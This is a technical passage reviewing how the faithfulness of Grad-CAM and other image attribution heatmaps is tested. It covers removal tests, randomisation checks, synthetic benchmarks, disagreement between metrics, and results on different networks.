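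Picard and colleagues proved that the way a test alters features can change which attribution method scores best, even with a linear model. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 6). Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 6, so the test favours a method that ranks $x_2$ first. If the test instead adds the same random noise to either feature, the score moves three times as far for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, whatever their values, so the test favours a method that ranks $x_1$ first. They show that gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and covering patches are optimal with a zero fill, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal with uniform noise.

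The two fills in this example correspond to the two meanings of "influence" that Ancona and colleagues distinguished in their investment example. A zero fill measures how much each feature contributed, while noise measures how strongly the score responds to a change. Some disagreement between fills is therefore legitimate. Since CAM methods are meant to measure contributions, a fill that represents "no information" seems the better match, if one exists.

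Insertion gave more stable rankings across 11 fills, but Picard and colleagues think the stability is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each partly filled image was to the network by its distance, in the network's internal features, from the most similar ordinary image. About 80% of the insertion score came from very unfamiliar images. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill, so it favours whichever method makes the image look normal in the fewest steps.

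By contrast, about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary, because the probability is highest while most of the photograph remains. The objection that the inputs are unfamiliar to the network is therefore weaker for deletion than Hooker and colleagues' result with 90% of the pixels missing suggests. But of these tests, deletion also produces the rankings that depend most on the fill.

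Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information without making the image unfamiliar to the network, but none of the existing fills they tried achieved both. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class when the image contained only the fill. They instead generate a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces no response in its last feature layer. They report that this gives a better compromise between the two aims, though a patch that produces no response by itself might produce one next to the rest of a photograph.

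Researchers still don't agree on a standard set-up. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average training colour for both deletion and insertion, unlike Petsiuk and colleagues. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test records confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) avoids filling by generating a new input without the content in question, and compares the result with deleting an equal amount at random.

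Even if the missing pixels were filled in perfectly, a high insertion score would show that the restored pixels are enough to produce the class, but not that the network processes them as it did in the full image. For this reason, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises heatmaps directly for the insertion score and then examines the network's hidden layers.

### Why a test needs a random control

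A deletion or insertion score depends on the network, the images and the fill, so it means little unless we also know what a random ordering of the pixels would score. Random order scored 0.09 in Zhang and colleagues' insertion test for A-FMI, but 0.90 in a recent study of plant diseases.

That study, *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. Ahmed and Syfullah also wrote *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, which uses a similar network and nearly the same tests. The table gives the results of both studies.

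| Order of pixels | Sign language, deletion | Sign language, insertion | Plant disease, deletion | Plant disease, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.225 | 0.902 |

For sign language, Grad-CAM clearly beat random order on both tests. For plant disease, its high insertion score of 0.932 was only slightly above the 0.902 for random order. The largest possible improvement over random order was about 0.098, and Grad-CAM achieved 0.030, or 31% of it. In the sign-language study, it achieved 72% of the possible improvement.

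Even the small gain for plants is uncertain. Mandal and colleagues used 200 images for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ but only 50 for the random control, so part of the difference could come from the choice of images.

Both methods did worse than random on the deletion test for plants. Mandal and colleagues discount this result because a leaf fills most of each photograph and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased leaf. They consider insertion and average drop more informative for these images, and say that both measures favour the heatmaps over the control. But their table gives no average drop for the control.

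Their explanation is plausible, since random deletion puts holes in every part of the leaf and leaves no patch of texture intact. But those holes may lower the score by damaging the image rather than by removing evidence. Scattered holes probably affect the network much as noise does. In Mandal and colleagues' own robustness tests, the network's accuracy, averaged over five strengths, was 63% on images with added noise and 90% on blurred ones.

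The deletion tests almost certainly used a harsher fill, such as a constant colour, than the blurred baseline that both papers describe. Deleting pixels in random order produces the same kinds of partly filled images as restoring them in random order, only in reverse, so random order would score about the same on both tests if they used the same fill. For plants, it scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion.

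This would explain why insertion was so easy for the plant network. The network is robust to blur, so it may have recognised many of the diseases before the test restored any pixels. If so, the insertion test was not much better than the deletion test at distinguishing good heatmaps from bad ones.

It's also hard to justify discounting the deletion test for plant images while trusting it for sign language images. If the shape of the removed area can produce a high score on leaves, the control needs to remove an area of the same shape.

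A fairer control would shuffle the cells of each Grad-CAM grid before enlarging it, so that the test removed blobs of about the same size as Grad-CAM's but in random places. If Grad-CAM did better than this control on the plant images, Mandal and colleagues' explanation would look right. If it didn't, the heatmaps would be no better than chance at finding the parts of the leaf that the network needed.

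## Tests that change the network or the class explained

Removal tests can't distinguish the effect of losing evidence from the effect of damaging the image. Other tests leave the image intact. Some scramble the network's parameters and check whether the heatmap changes. Some use networks or images built so that researchers know the right answer in advance, and others compute the heatmap for a different class.

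### The randomisation check

An edge detector traces the outline of a bird without using any network, and the result can look like a good explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular attribution methods produce maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's. They proposed two checks to catch methods that ignore what the network learned:

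1. Scramble the parameters. Compute a heatmap, replace the last layer's parameters with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again. Then scramble the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer, comparing each new heatmap with the original. A variant scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the rest as they were.
2. Shuffle the labels. Train a second network of the same design on the same images with randomly reassigned labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Then compare the two networks' heatmaps for new images.

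If a heatmap stays the same after the network's weights are randomized, it can't depend on anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. They ran the same check on small networks that classify digits and clothing, and also trained those networks on shuffled labels as a second check. Grad-CAM passed because its heatmaps changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's map did change, but it still gave positive credit to most of the digit.

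The signs of the credits from integrated gradients became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of the bird remained visible because the method multiplies a gradient by the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map whatever the parameters are.

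Grad-CAM passed less clearly on one of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's heatmaps on Inception-v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because smooth heatmaps with large blank areas resemble each other anyway.

The first stages of scrambling are also easy for Grad-CAM to pass. As long as the scrambling stays above the target layer, the feature maps don't change, but Grad-CAM computes the map weights from the head, so a random head gives random weights. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the head, so it would return the same heatmap until the scrambling reached the target layer.

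### A heatmap can pass and still be wrong

The check shows that a heatmap depends on the parameters, but not that it depends on them in the right way. Suppose the target layer has two 2×2 maps. The trained head uses only the top left cell of the first map, with weight 1. After scrambling, it uses only the top right cell of the second map, also with weight 1. (A random head wouldn't have exact zeros, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) The cells below run from top left to bottom right.

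| | Values |
|---|---|
| First map | 4, 0, 0, 4 |
| Second map | 0, 4, 4, 0 |
| Grad-CAM, trained head | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Grad-CAM, scrambled head | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The two heatmaps have no highlighted cell in common, so Grad-CAM passes the test as clearly as possible. But half the credit in each heatmap goes to a cell that the head can't use. The same error appeared in the network with the blind strip after real training.

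Even pure noise can pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that this follows from how SSIM is computed. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two heatmaps, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares the patches' means by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero, which makes this factor very small. The check treats low similarity as good, so a method that returned random numbers would get a nearly perfect score. Noisy methods such as plain gradients have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

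### Some similarity is legitimate

Binder and colleagues began by observing that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on a test that randomized the network, but clearly beat the gradient methods on a removal test that replaced highlighted patches with blurred ones. They give two reasons why even a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized.

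Strong responses tend to matter whatever the next layer's weights are. Suppose a unit with random, zero-mean weights receives two equally large groups of responses, one ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. The same reasoning applies to CAM heatmaps. With random map weights, the cells where many filters respond strongly usually have the most extreme values, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem about untrained networks.

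The other reason is that scrambling may not change the network's output much. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with their original values. A faithful heatmap should then also stay similar.

The images can cause the same problem. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so a random network's output depends on the digit too. Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different evidence from a random one. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a particular group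 of classes. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed their version of it. They compared a handful of heatmaps by eye. The heatmaps show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but a method that does so only on specially designed tasks would still be a poor choice for checking an ordinary classifier.

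Binder and colleagues would use the check only to test whether the parameters affect the attribution at all, and would stop ranking methods by how much the attribution changes. This seems right. A method whose output doesn't depend on the parameters can't explain the network, but a larger change isn't necessarily better.

### Attempts to repair the check

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to make the amount of change meaningful. Their "smooth" version of the test scrambles the network from the first layer upwards, so that strong responses from the trained layers don't remain. It also averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods.

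Their "efficient" version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes. If $e$ is the original heatmap and $\hat e$ the one after scrambling, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the heatmap's values that fall in the $i$-th of several equal ranges. A high $\xi$ means that the values are widely spread. The reasoning is that a random network's output is close to uninformative, so its heatmap should be too.

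The experiments covered ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all ten, including guided backpropagation, passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no. The rankings differed a lot between the original and efficient versions of the test. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM by a small margin.

Another weakness of the efficient version is that $\xi$ doesn't depend on where the values are in the heatmap. In the 2×2 example, both heatmaps contain two ones and two zeros, so the score is 0, the same as if nothing had changed. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable all three versions are, including whether their results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under serious ones. The new versions usually scored higher than the original, but none scored above 0.74 out of 1.

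### DiFull

A more direct test uses a network that can't use certain parts of the image. In the grid test described earlier, all four photographs could influence the class score, so credit outside the target photograph wasn't necessarily wrong. Rao and colleagues designed DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", to remove this ambiguity:

1. Arrange four photographs in a 2×2 grid. Three show different classes, and the one in the bottom right repeats the class in the top left.
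2. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so that no cell's receptive field crosses a border.
3. Give each photograph its own copy of the head, which pools only that photograph's cells.
4. Compute a heatmap for the score from one head, and measure the share of positive credit inside that head's photograph.

The correct share is exactly 1, because the other three photographs can't affect the score. Repeating the class shows whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class, even where the network doesn't use it. A method that credits both copies equally gets a share of about 0.5.

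At the last layer, every CAM method tested except LayerCAM did worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid test, because these methods also credited the disconnected copy. They include Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM. The cause is again that they use a single weight per map, which LayerCAM doesn't.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect at every layer. They fell slightly short because enlarging the grid blurs attribution across the borders. HiResCAM's formula is gradient times input at the last layer, so this result also supports HiResCAM.

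Guided backpropagation was also nearly perfect on DiFull, but it fails the randomisation check. Grad-CAM passes the randomisation check but fails DiFull. Each test therefore detects only one kind of error, and a method needs to pass both before anyone relies on it.

RISE, which did well on Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, localised credit well for only about half of the DiFull images. A single random mask often reveals part of the right photograph and part of another, and RISE credits both parts equally.

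For a ResNet-18, however, DiFull itself causes Grad-CAM's failure. The usual head pools the whole grid, and Grad-CAM is exact for the cells that enter the pooling. In DiFull, each head pools only a quarter of the grid, and Grad-CAM would be exact again if it averaged the gradient over that quarter alone. Its failure is therefore relevant to networks like VGG-16 but not to an ordinary ResNet. Rao and colleagues also built a more natural version, DiPart, in which receptive fields can cross the borders, and got similar results.

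DiFull can't test whether a method divides credit correctly within the right photograph. If that photograph showed a dog, a heatmap that highlighted the wrong part of the dog would still get a full score.

### Images with planted evidence

Synthetic images allow finer tests, because the designer decides which features identify the class. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail on the same neutral body, and the software can re-render any bird without one of these parts. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. This avoids the main objection to removal tests on photographs.

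To score a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues add up the credit inside each part. Their correctness test removes the parts one at a time and compares the resulting falls in class score with the credits. For $N$ images, it is

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the five credits and the five falls for image $n$. A score of 1 means that the orders always match, and unrelated orders give about 0.5. They also test what they call completeness, which here means that the heatmap highlights all the parts the network needs, not that the credits add up to the score. For instance, keeping only the highlighted parts should leave the prediction unchanged, while removing them should change it.

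Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that this may be because its heatmaps are coarse and the parts are small. That is plausible, since a single cell of a ResNet-50's last grid may cover both the beak and the eyes. Correctness was a weak point for every method they examined, which they take to mean that attribution methods are better at finding important areas than at ranking them.

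Part of this weakness may come from the test. The 50 species use only a small share of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so any four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. As with redundant feature maps, removing a single part may then hardly change the score, even if the network uses all five. Small differences between these drops in score could decide the ranking.

More recent benchmarks use simpler images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Some shapes are very small, to challenge the blob-like heatmaps that CAM methods produce. The background gives no information about the class, so the benchmark assumes that an accurate network must use the shape. But a network could tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, and a faithful heatmap would then mark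 only that corner.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) scored several methods by overlap on synthetic data, before applying its own method to medical images.

| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| CAM | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.7% |
| VA-GAN | 87.2% |
| Integrated CX-GAN | 91.4% |

These numbers don't show that the last two methods, which train image generators, are more faithful. A generator can learn what distinguishes two groups of images without explaining any particular classifier, so it may find everything the designers planted even if the classifier used only part of it. IoU also penalises a coarse grid heavily when the planted feature is small. The gap between CAM and Grad-CAM is odd, since the two methods agree at the last layer of a network with global average pooling. The two scores probably come from different networks or layers.

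A better test is to train two networks on the same images to use different evidence. Yona and Greenfeld did this by adding a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits. One network learned to identify the digit and the other to identify the added shape, if any, and both reached 99% accuracy. A faithful method should highlight different things for the two networks, whereas an edge detector would highlight the same things for both. Yona and Greenfeld tried only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which both highlighted the right object in their examples, but the same test would work for CAM methods.

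### Changing the class

Another test compares one network's heatmaps for two different classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed heatmaps for the two classes that a network ranked highest, took the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and measured the percentage of these pixels that the two sets shared. Two random selections would share about 5%. They counted a method as class-sensitive if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%, which is a lenient standard.

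They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. The table shows which methods met the standard on ImageNet. CASE is their own method.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
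| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A high overlap, which Williamson and colleagues regard as a failure of the method, may accurately describe the network. The top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the network may recognise both by the same muzzle. In a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM at the maps that enter the final pooling layer divides the raw score exactly among the cells, so a large overlap there means that the two scores come from the same places. The test is also coarse. On a 7×7 grid, 5% of the image is about two and a half cells, so the result depends mostly on where the heatmap peaks.

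The results for DenseNet-201 depended on the target layer. When Williamson and colleagues moved from the last convolution to the normalisation step just before the pooling, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. They recommend choosing layers where few feature maps are active, because these give more class-specific heatmaps. But the last convolution in a DenseNet-201 contributes only 32 of the 1,920 maps that reach the classifier. A heatmap from that layer alone is more specific partly because it omits over 98% of the maps, and so most of the evidence.

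CASE is designed to remove evidence that classes share. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients at the target layer. If $g$ is the target's gradient and $\bar g$ is this average, CASE replaces $g$ with

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

which removes the part of $g$ that points in the same direction as $\bar g$. It then combines the result with the feature maps as usual. A lower overlap is therefore what we would expect from its construction, and isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

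CASE can also remove evidence that favours the target. Suppose two features both have the value 1, the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the average competitor's is (2, 0). With linear scores, the target scores 4 and the competitor 2, and each feature provides half of the lead. But $g^\perp$ is (0, 1), so CASE attributes nothing to the first feature. Subtracting the competitor's gradient would give (1, 1), which accounts for the lead exactly.

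In a test that removed the brightest 5% of pixels, CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM. Confidence fell by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, and by 13.2 and 13.3 on VGG-19. LayerCAM (15.4) and Score-CAM (14.7) did significantly better than CASE on VGG-19. Williamson and colleagues say that Grad-CAM++ did too, but in their table confidence fell by only 10.2 points with it.

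*FunnyBirds* has a stricter class-change test because it checks whether the heatmap moves to the right place. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share a different pair of parts with it. The heatmap for each species should give more credit to the pair that species shares with the bird than to the other pair. They include only images where removing a species' own pair lowers that species' score more than removing the other pair does, so the test reflects which parts the network uses as well as how the birds were designed.

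### Networks built to mislead

All these tests assume that nobody designed the network to produce misleading heatmaps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that further training can make an existing network's heatmaps, including Grad-CAM's, misleading while barely changing its accuracy.

For a network with global average pooling, simple arithmetic on the weights can achieve something similar without any training. Suppose the horse classifier has one filter that responds to the watermark and another that responds to the horse's body, and each filter's map has a value of 1 in a single cell. For the class "horse", the watermark map has a weight of 5 and the body map has a weight of 0. For the only other class, both weights are 0. Suppose we then add 20 to the body map's weight for both classes.

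Both scores rise by the same amount on every image, so the probabilities don't change. But the Grad-CAM heatmap for "horse" now has a value of 20 on the horse's body and 5 on the watermark. After rescaling, the body is four times as bright as the watermark, although the network still distinguishes the classes only by the watermark. The heatmap is faithful to the raw score, which includes the body's contribution, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the network predicted "horse".

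Taking gradients of the probability would defeat this trick, because anything added equally to every class score cancels out. It might not defeat further training, which can also change the feature maps. The randomisation check wouldn't help, because Grad-CAM would still pass it on the altered network. The check tests whether the method responds to the parameters, not whether someone chose them to deceive.

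A hospital that buys a classifier therefore shouldn't accept plausible heatmaps as proof that the classifier uses sensible evidence, especially if the supplier chose the method, the target layer and the examples. A heatmap that highlights a metal token is a good reason to investigate, but the network may still rely on the token when the heatmap highlights the lungs. It would be safer to paint the token out of some scans, add it to others, and see whether the predictions change. To hide a dependence on the token from that test, the supplier would have to change how the network classifies those scans, not just how its heatmaps look.

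## Whether the tests agree, and how results vary between networks

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that the many tests of faithfulness mostly agree about which heatmaps are good, or that an attribution method that does well on one network also does well on others. We would expect the first if the tests all measured the same property, and the second if faithfulness depended only on the attribution method.

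### How reliable the measures are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their approach from psychological testing, where a measure is valid if it measures what its designers intended and reliable if its results are consistent. Nobody can check validity directly without knowing the correct heatmaps, but an unreliable measure can't be valid.

They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed heatmaps for all 10,000 test images with four pixel-level methods and an edge detector. They tested no CAM methods. Two of their three measures remove up to 100 pixels, one starting from the highest-ranked and the other from the lowest-ranked, and average the fall in confidence across the removal steps. The third removes single pixels and correlates each pixel's credit with the resulting fall in confidence.

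To see whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives alpha for the four methods, excluding the edge detector, with two ways of filling the removed pixels.

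| Measure | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value only to 0.48. The average scores over 10,000 images were very precise, but the method with the best average could easily do worse than another method on a single image, which matters to a doctor looking at one scan.

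A valid measure can still have low consistency, because the faithfulness of a method can vary between images. For example, a method that suffers from saturated gradients could be the most faithful on most images and the least faithful on the rest, and a valid measure would rank it accordingly. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats an identical ranking on every image as the ideal, which seems too strict for the same reason.

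Tomsett and colleagues also compared the measures with each other, using rank correlations across the images for each method. The single-pixel measure correlated weakly with removing the highest-ranked pixels first (0.00 to 0.34) and slightly negatively with removing the lowest-ranked first (−0.22 to −0.09). The correlation between the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

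When the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, a small fall in confidence is good, so a negative correlation with the other measures would indicate agreement. The correlations seem to use the raw scores. If so, the 0.77 means that SHAP's heatmaps tended to do well on one measure for the images where they did badly on the other, probably because the network's confidence in some images falls quickly whichever pixels are removed.

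The two removal orders also gave opposite rankings of the methods on average. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first made the edge detector one of the best methods, although it uses no information from the network. The edge detector gives low ranks to large areas of flat colour, which the test can replace with the average colour with little effect on the network's output. Rong and colleagues' smoother filling made the two orders agree much better, so the fill causes some of this disagreement.

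*DocXEval* (2026), a more recent study, found closer agreement when it compared how different measures rank attribution methods for networks that process documents. Five faithfulness measures correlated strongly, and sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with the rest. These are correlations between rankings of methods, not between scores for single images, so they don't contradict Tomsett and colleagues' results. They are also weaker confirmation than they appear, because most such measures remove features and record the output, so a fill that damages the input could distort all their results in the same way.

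It's unclear how far either result applies to CAM heatmaps. *NObSP* (2026) tests class activation maps by removing whole regions, on the grounds that removing single pixels doesn't suit their coarse grid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That is better than picking one, but it doesn't settle which measure to believe when they disagree.

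### Do ten measures share one best answer?

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, argue that the measures have more in common than their conflicting results suggest. Of the ten measures they consider, four compare the credit assigned to a set of features with the effect of removing that set. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the ranking of the features.

Let $s_j$ be the credit for feature $j$, and $\Delta(I)$ the change in output when the features in a set $I$ are removed. Guo and colleagues suppose that for every input, there are credits that maximise the correlation

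$$\tau\Big[\Big(\sum_{j\in I_i}s_j\Big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \big(\Delta(I_i)\big)_{i=1}^{N}\Big]$$

for every collection of sets $I_1,\dots,I_N$ at once. Such credits would be optimal on the four correlation measures by definition. They would also be optimal on the six ranking measures. A set with more total credit would never have a smaller effect, so removing features from the highest credit down would do at least as much damage at every step as any other order.

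Guo and colleagues say that they establish the existence of an optimal explanation, but their proposition assumes it, and that assumption can fail. Suppose a photograph shows two hens, and the output falls by 1 if both are hidden but stays the same if either is visible. Removing a patch of sky, the same patch plus the left hen, and both hens has effects of 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is perfect only if adding the left hen to the sky adds no credit, so the left hen must get zero. The same comparison with the right hen in place of the left shows that the right hen must get zero too. But then both hens together have no credit, although hiding them is the only removal that has an effect, so no assignment of credit is optimal for both comparisons.

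The shared optimum exists if removing each feature lowers the output by a fixed amount, regardless of which other features are missing. Ancona and colleagues found essentially the same limit for sensitivity-n, and most of what a deep network does with pixels falls outside it.

The theorem also assumes that the method of removal stays the same. Picard and colleagues proved that filling with zeros and adding noise can favour different attributions, even for a linear model. The best attribution may therefore differ between measures that use different fills, as deletion and insertion often do.

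Even if the same heatmap scored best on every measure, the measures could still disagree about imperfect heatmaps. Suppose an image has three parts, and removing them lowers a score of 10 by 6, 3 and 1 respectively, whatever the order of removal. The table compares the correct credits with two wrong heatmaps. The correlation is between the credit each part receives and the drop in score when only that part is removed.

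| Credits | Correlation (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 5, 6, 0 | 0.70 | 4.33 |
| 6, 1, 5 | 0.30 | 4.00 |

Both measures prefer the correct credits, but they disagree about which wrong heatmap is better. Real comparisons are nearly always between imperfect heatmaps.

Guo and colleagues then trained a network to produce heatmaps. They trained it on heatmaps from existing methods that did well on all ten measures, and also optimized it for the correlation above. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this network's heatmaps had an average rank of 3.3 among 15 methods on the ten measures, compared with 7.0 for Grad-CAM, 7.1 for Score-CAM and 8.3 for Grad-CAM++.

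A method trained on the tests should do well on them, so this is weak evidence that its heatmaps are more faithful. It also didn't come close to a shared optimum, which would rank first on every measure. On DeiT, a vision transformer, one of the correlation measures was only 0.026 out of a possible 1. (A vision transformer splits the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between them, instead of sliding filters.)

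Grad-CAM's average rank was 6.6 on EfficientNet but 11.9 on DeiT. Its standing therefore depends on the network as well as the measure.

### Ninety versions of three networks

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) studied how explanations change as networks become more accurate. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the more modern ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of ten 80-class subsets of ImageNet, then selected three subsets for analysis, each with 4,000 test images. They took ten versions of the network from each training run on those subsets, with accuracies between about 10% and 80%. This gave 90 model states, which aren't independent because they come from only nine training runs.

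Every version was explained with Grad-CAM and CRAFT. CRAFT breaks the feature maps down into a smaller set of recurring patterns, called concepts, and estimates how much each concept contributes to the output.

Faithfulness Correlation, one of the four correlation measures in *DeepFaith*, was the only faithfulness measure applied to both methods. It showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either method on any of the networks. CRAFT was also tested by removing the most important concepts first and with a version of ROAR. On both tests, its scores rose with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt but stayed low for VGG-16.

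Göller and colleagues conclude that VGG-16's explanations are less faithful, but they base this on tests of CRAFT alone, which aren't evidence about Grad-CAM. Rising scores may also partly reflect rising confidence. A network that gives the right class a probability of 10% can lose at most 10 percentage points when a concept disappears, while a network at 80% can lose up to 80. Confidence can't be the whole explanation if VGG-16 became more confident too, but it makes the trend hard to interpret.

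They also measured how much the heatmaps changed when they altered the image slightly. Grad-CAM's heatmaps became less stable as accuracy rose, especially on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, although the abstract reports the opposite trend for ResNet-50. Grad-CAM was least stable on VGG-16 and most stable on ConvNeXt, but CRAFT showed the reverse order at high accuracy, so the stability of either network's explanations depends on the method.

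### A wafer-inspection audit

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, provide better evidence for separating the effect of the method from that of the network. They trained four kinds of network, three times each, to name the pattern of defects, such as a ring or a scratch, on maps of silicon wafers. Each pixel in a map marks a working chip, a defective chip or the background. They tested each kind of network on 594 maps in total.

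Jia and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest for a ResNet-18 with an added attention module. The network's confidence fell by only 0.029, 0.046 and 0.136, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a DenseNet-121, the falls were 0.106, 0.142 and 0.238. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, they were 0.362, 0.492 and 0.589. However, Jia and colleagues ranked ViT-Tiny's pixels with attention rollout, which combines the network's attention weights across its layers, so the larger falls could come from the network, the method or both.

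Their control experiments separate the two. The table gives deletion areas for one training run of each network, with 198 wafer maps and removed pixels set to zero. A lower area is better. Swin-Tiny is a transformer, but like a convolutional network, it keeps its features on a grid that shrinks from stage to stage.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
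| ResNet-18 with attention | 0.486 | – | 0.091 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | – | 0.130 | 0.508 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | – | 0.096 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.492 | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM performed close to a random pixel order on all four networks, but the choice of method made a large difference on each of them. On the ResNet, removing the pixels RISE identified had a much larger effect than removing those Grad-CAM identified. The small effect of removing Grad-CAM's pixels therefore wasn't because the network's evidence was too spread out for any heatmap to find.

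RISE had its usual advantage, however, since it hides parts of the image in the same way as the test.

The coarse grid probably explains much of Grad-CAM's failure. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so a 64×64 wafer map leaves a 2×2 grid at the last convolutional layer. If the network averages those cells before its final linear layer, Grad-CAM divides the raw score exactly among the four of them. But each cell's receptive field covers the whole wafer, so a cell in one corner can respond to a scratch in another. In Jia and colleagues' examples, the ResNet's heatmaps highlighted nearly the same corner for all nine classes. This may be an extreme case of Grad-CAM correctly measuring each cell's contribution without showing which pixels produced it.

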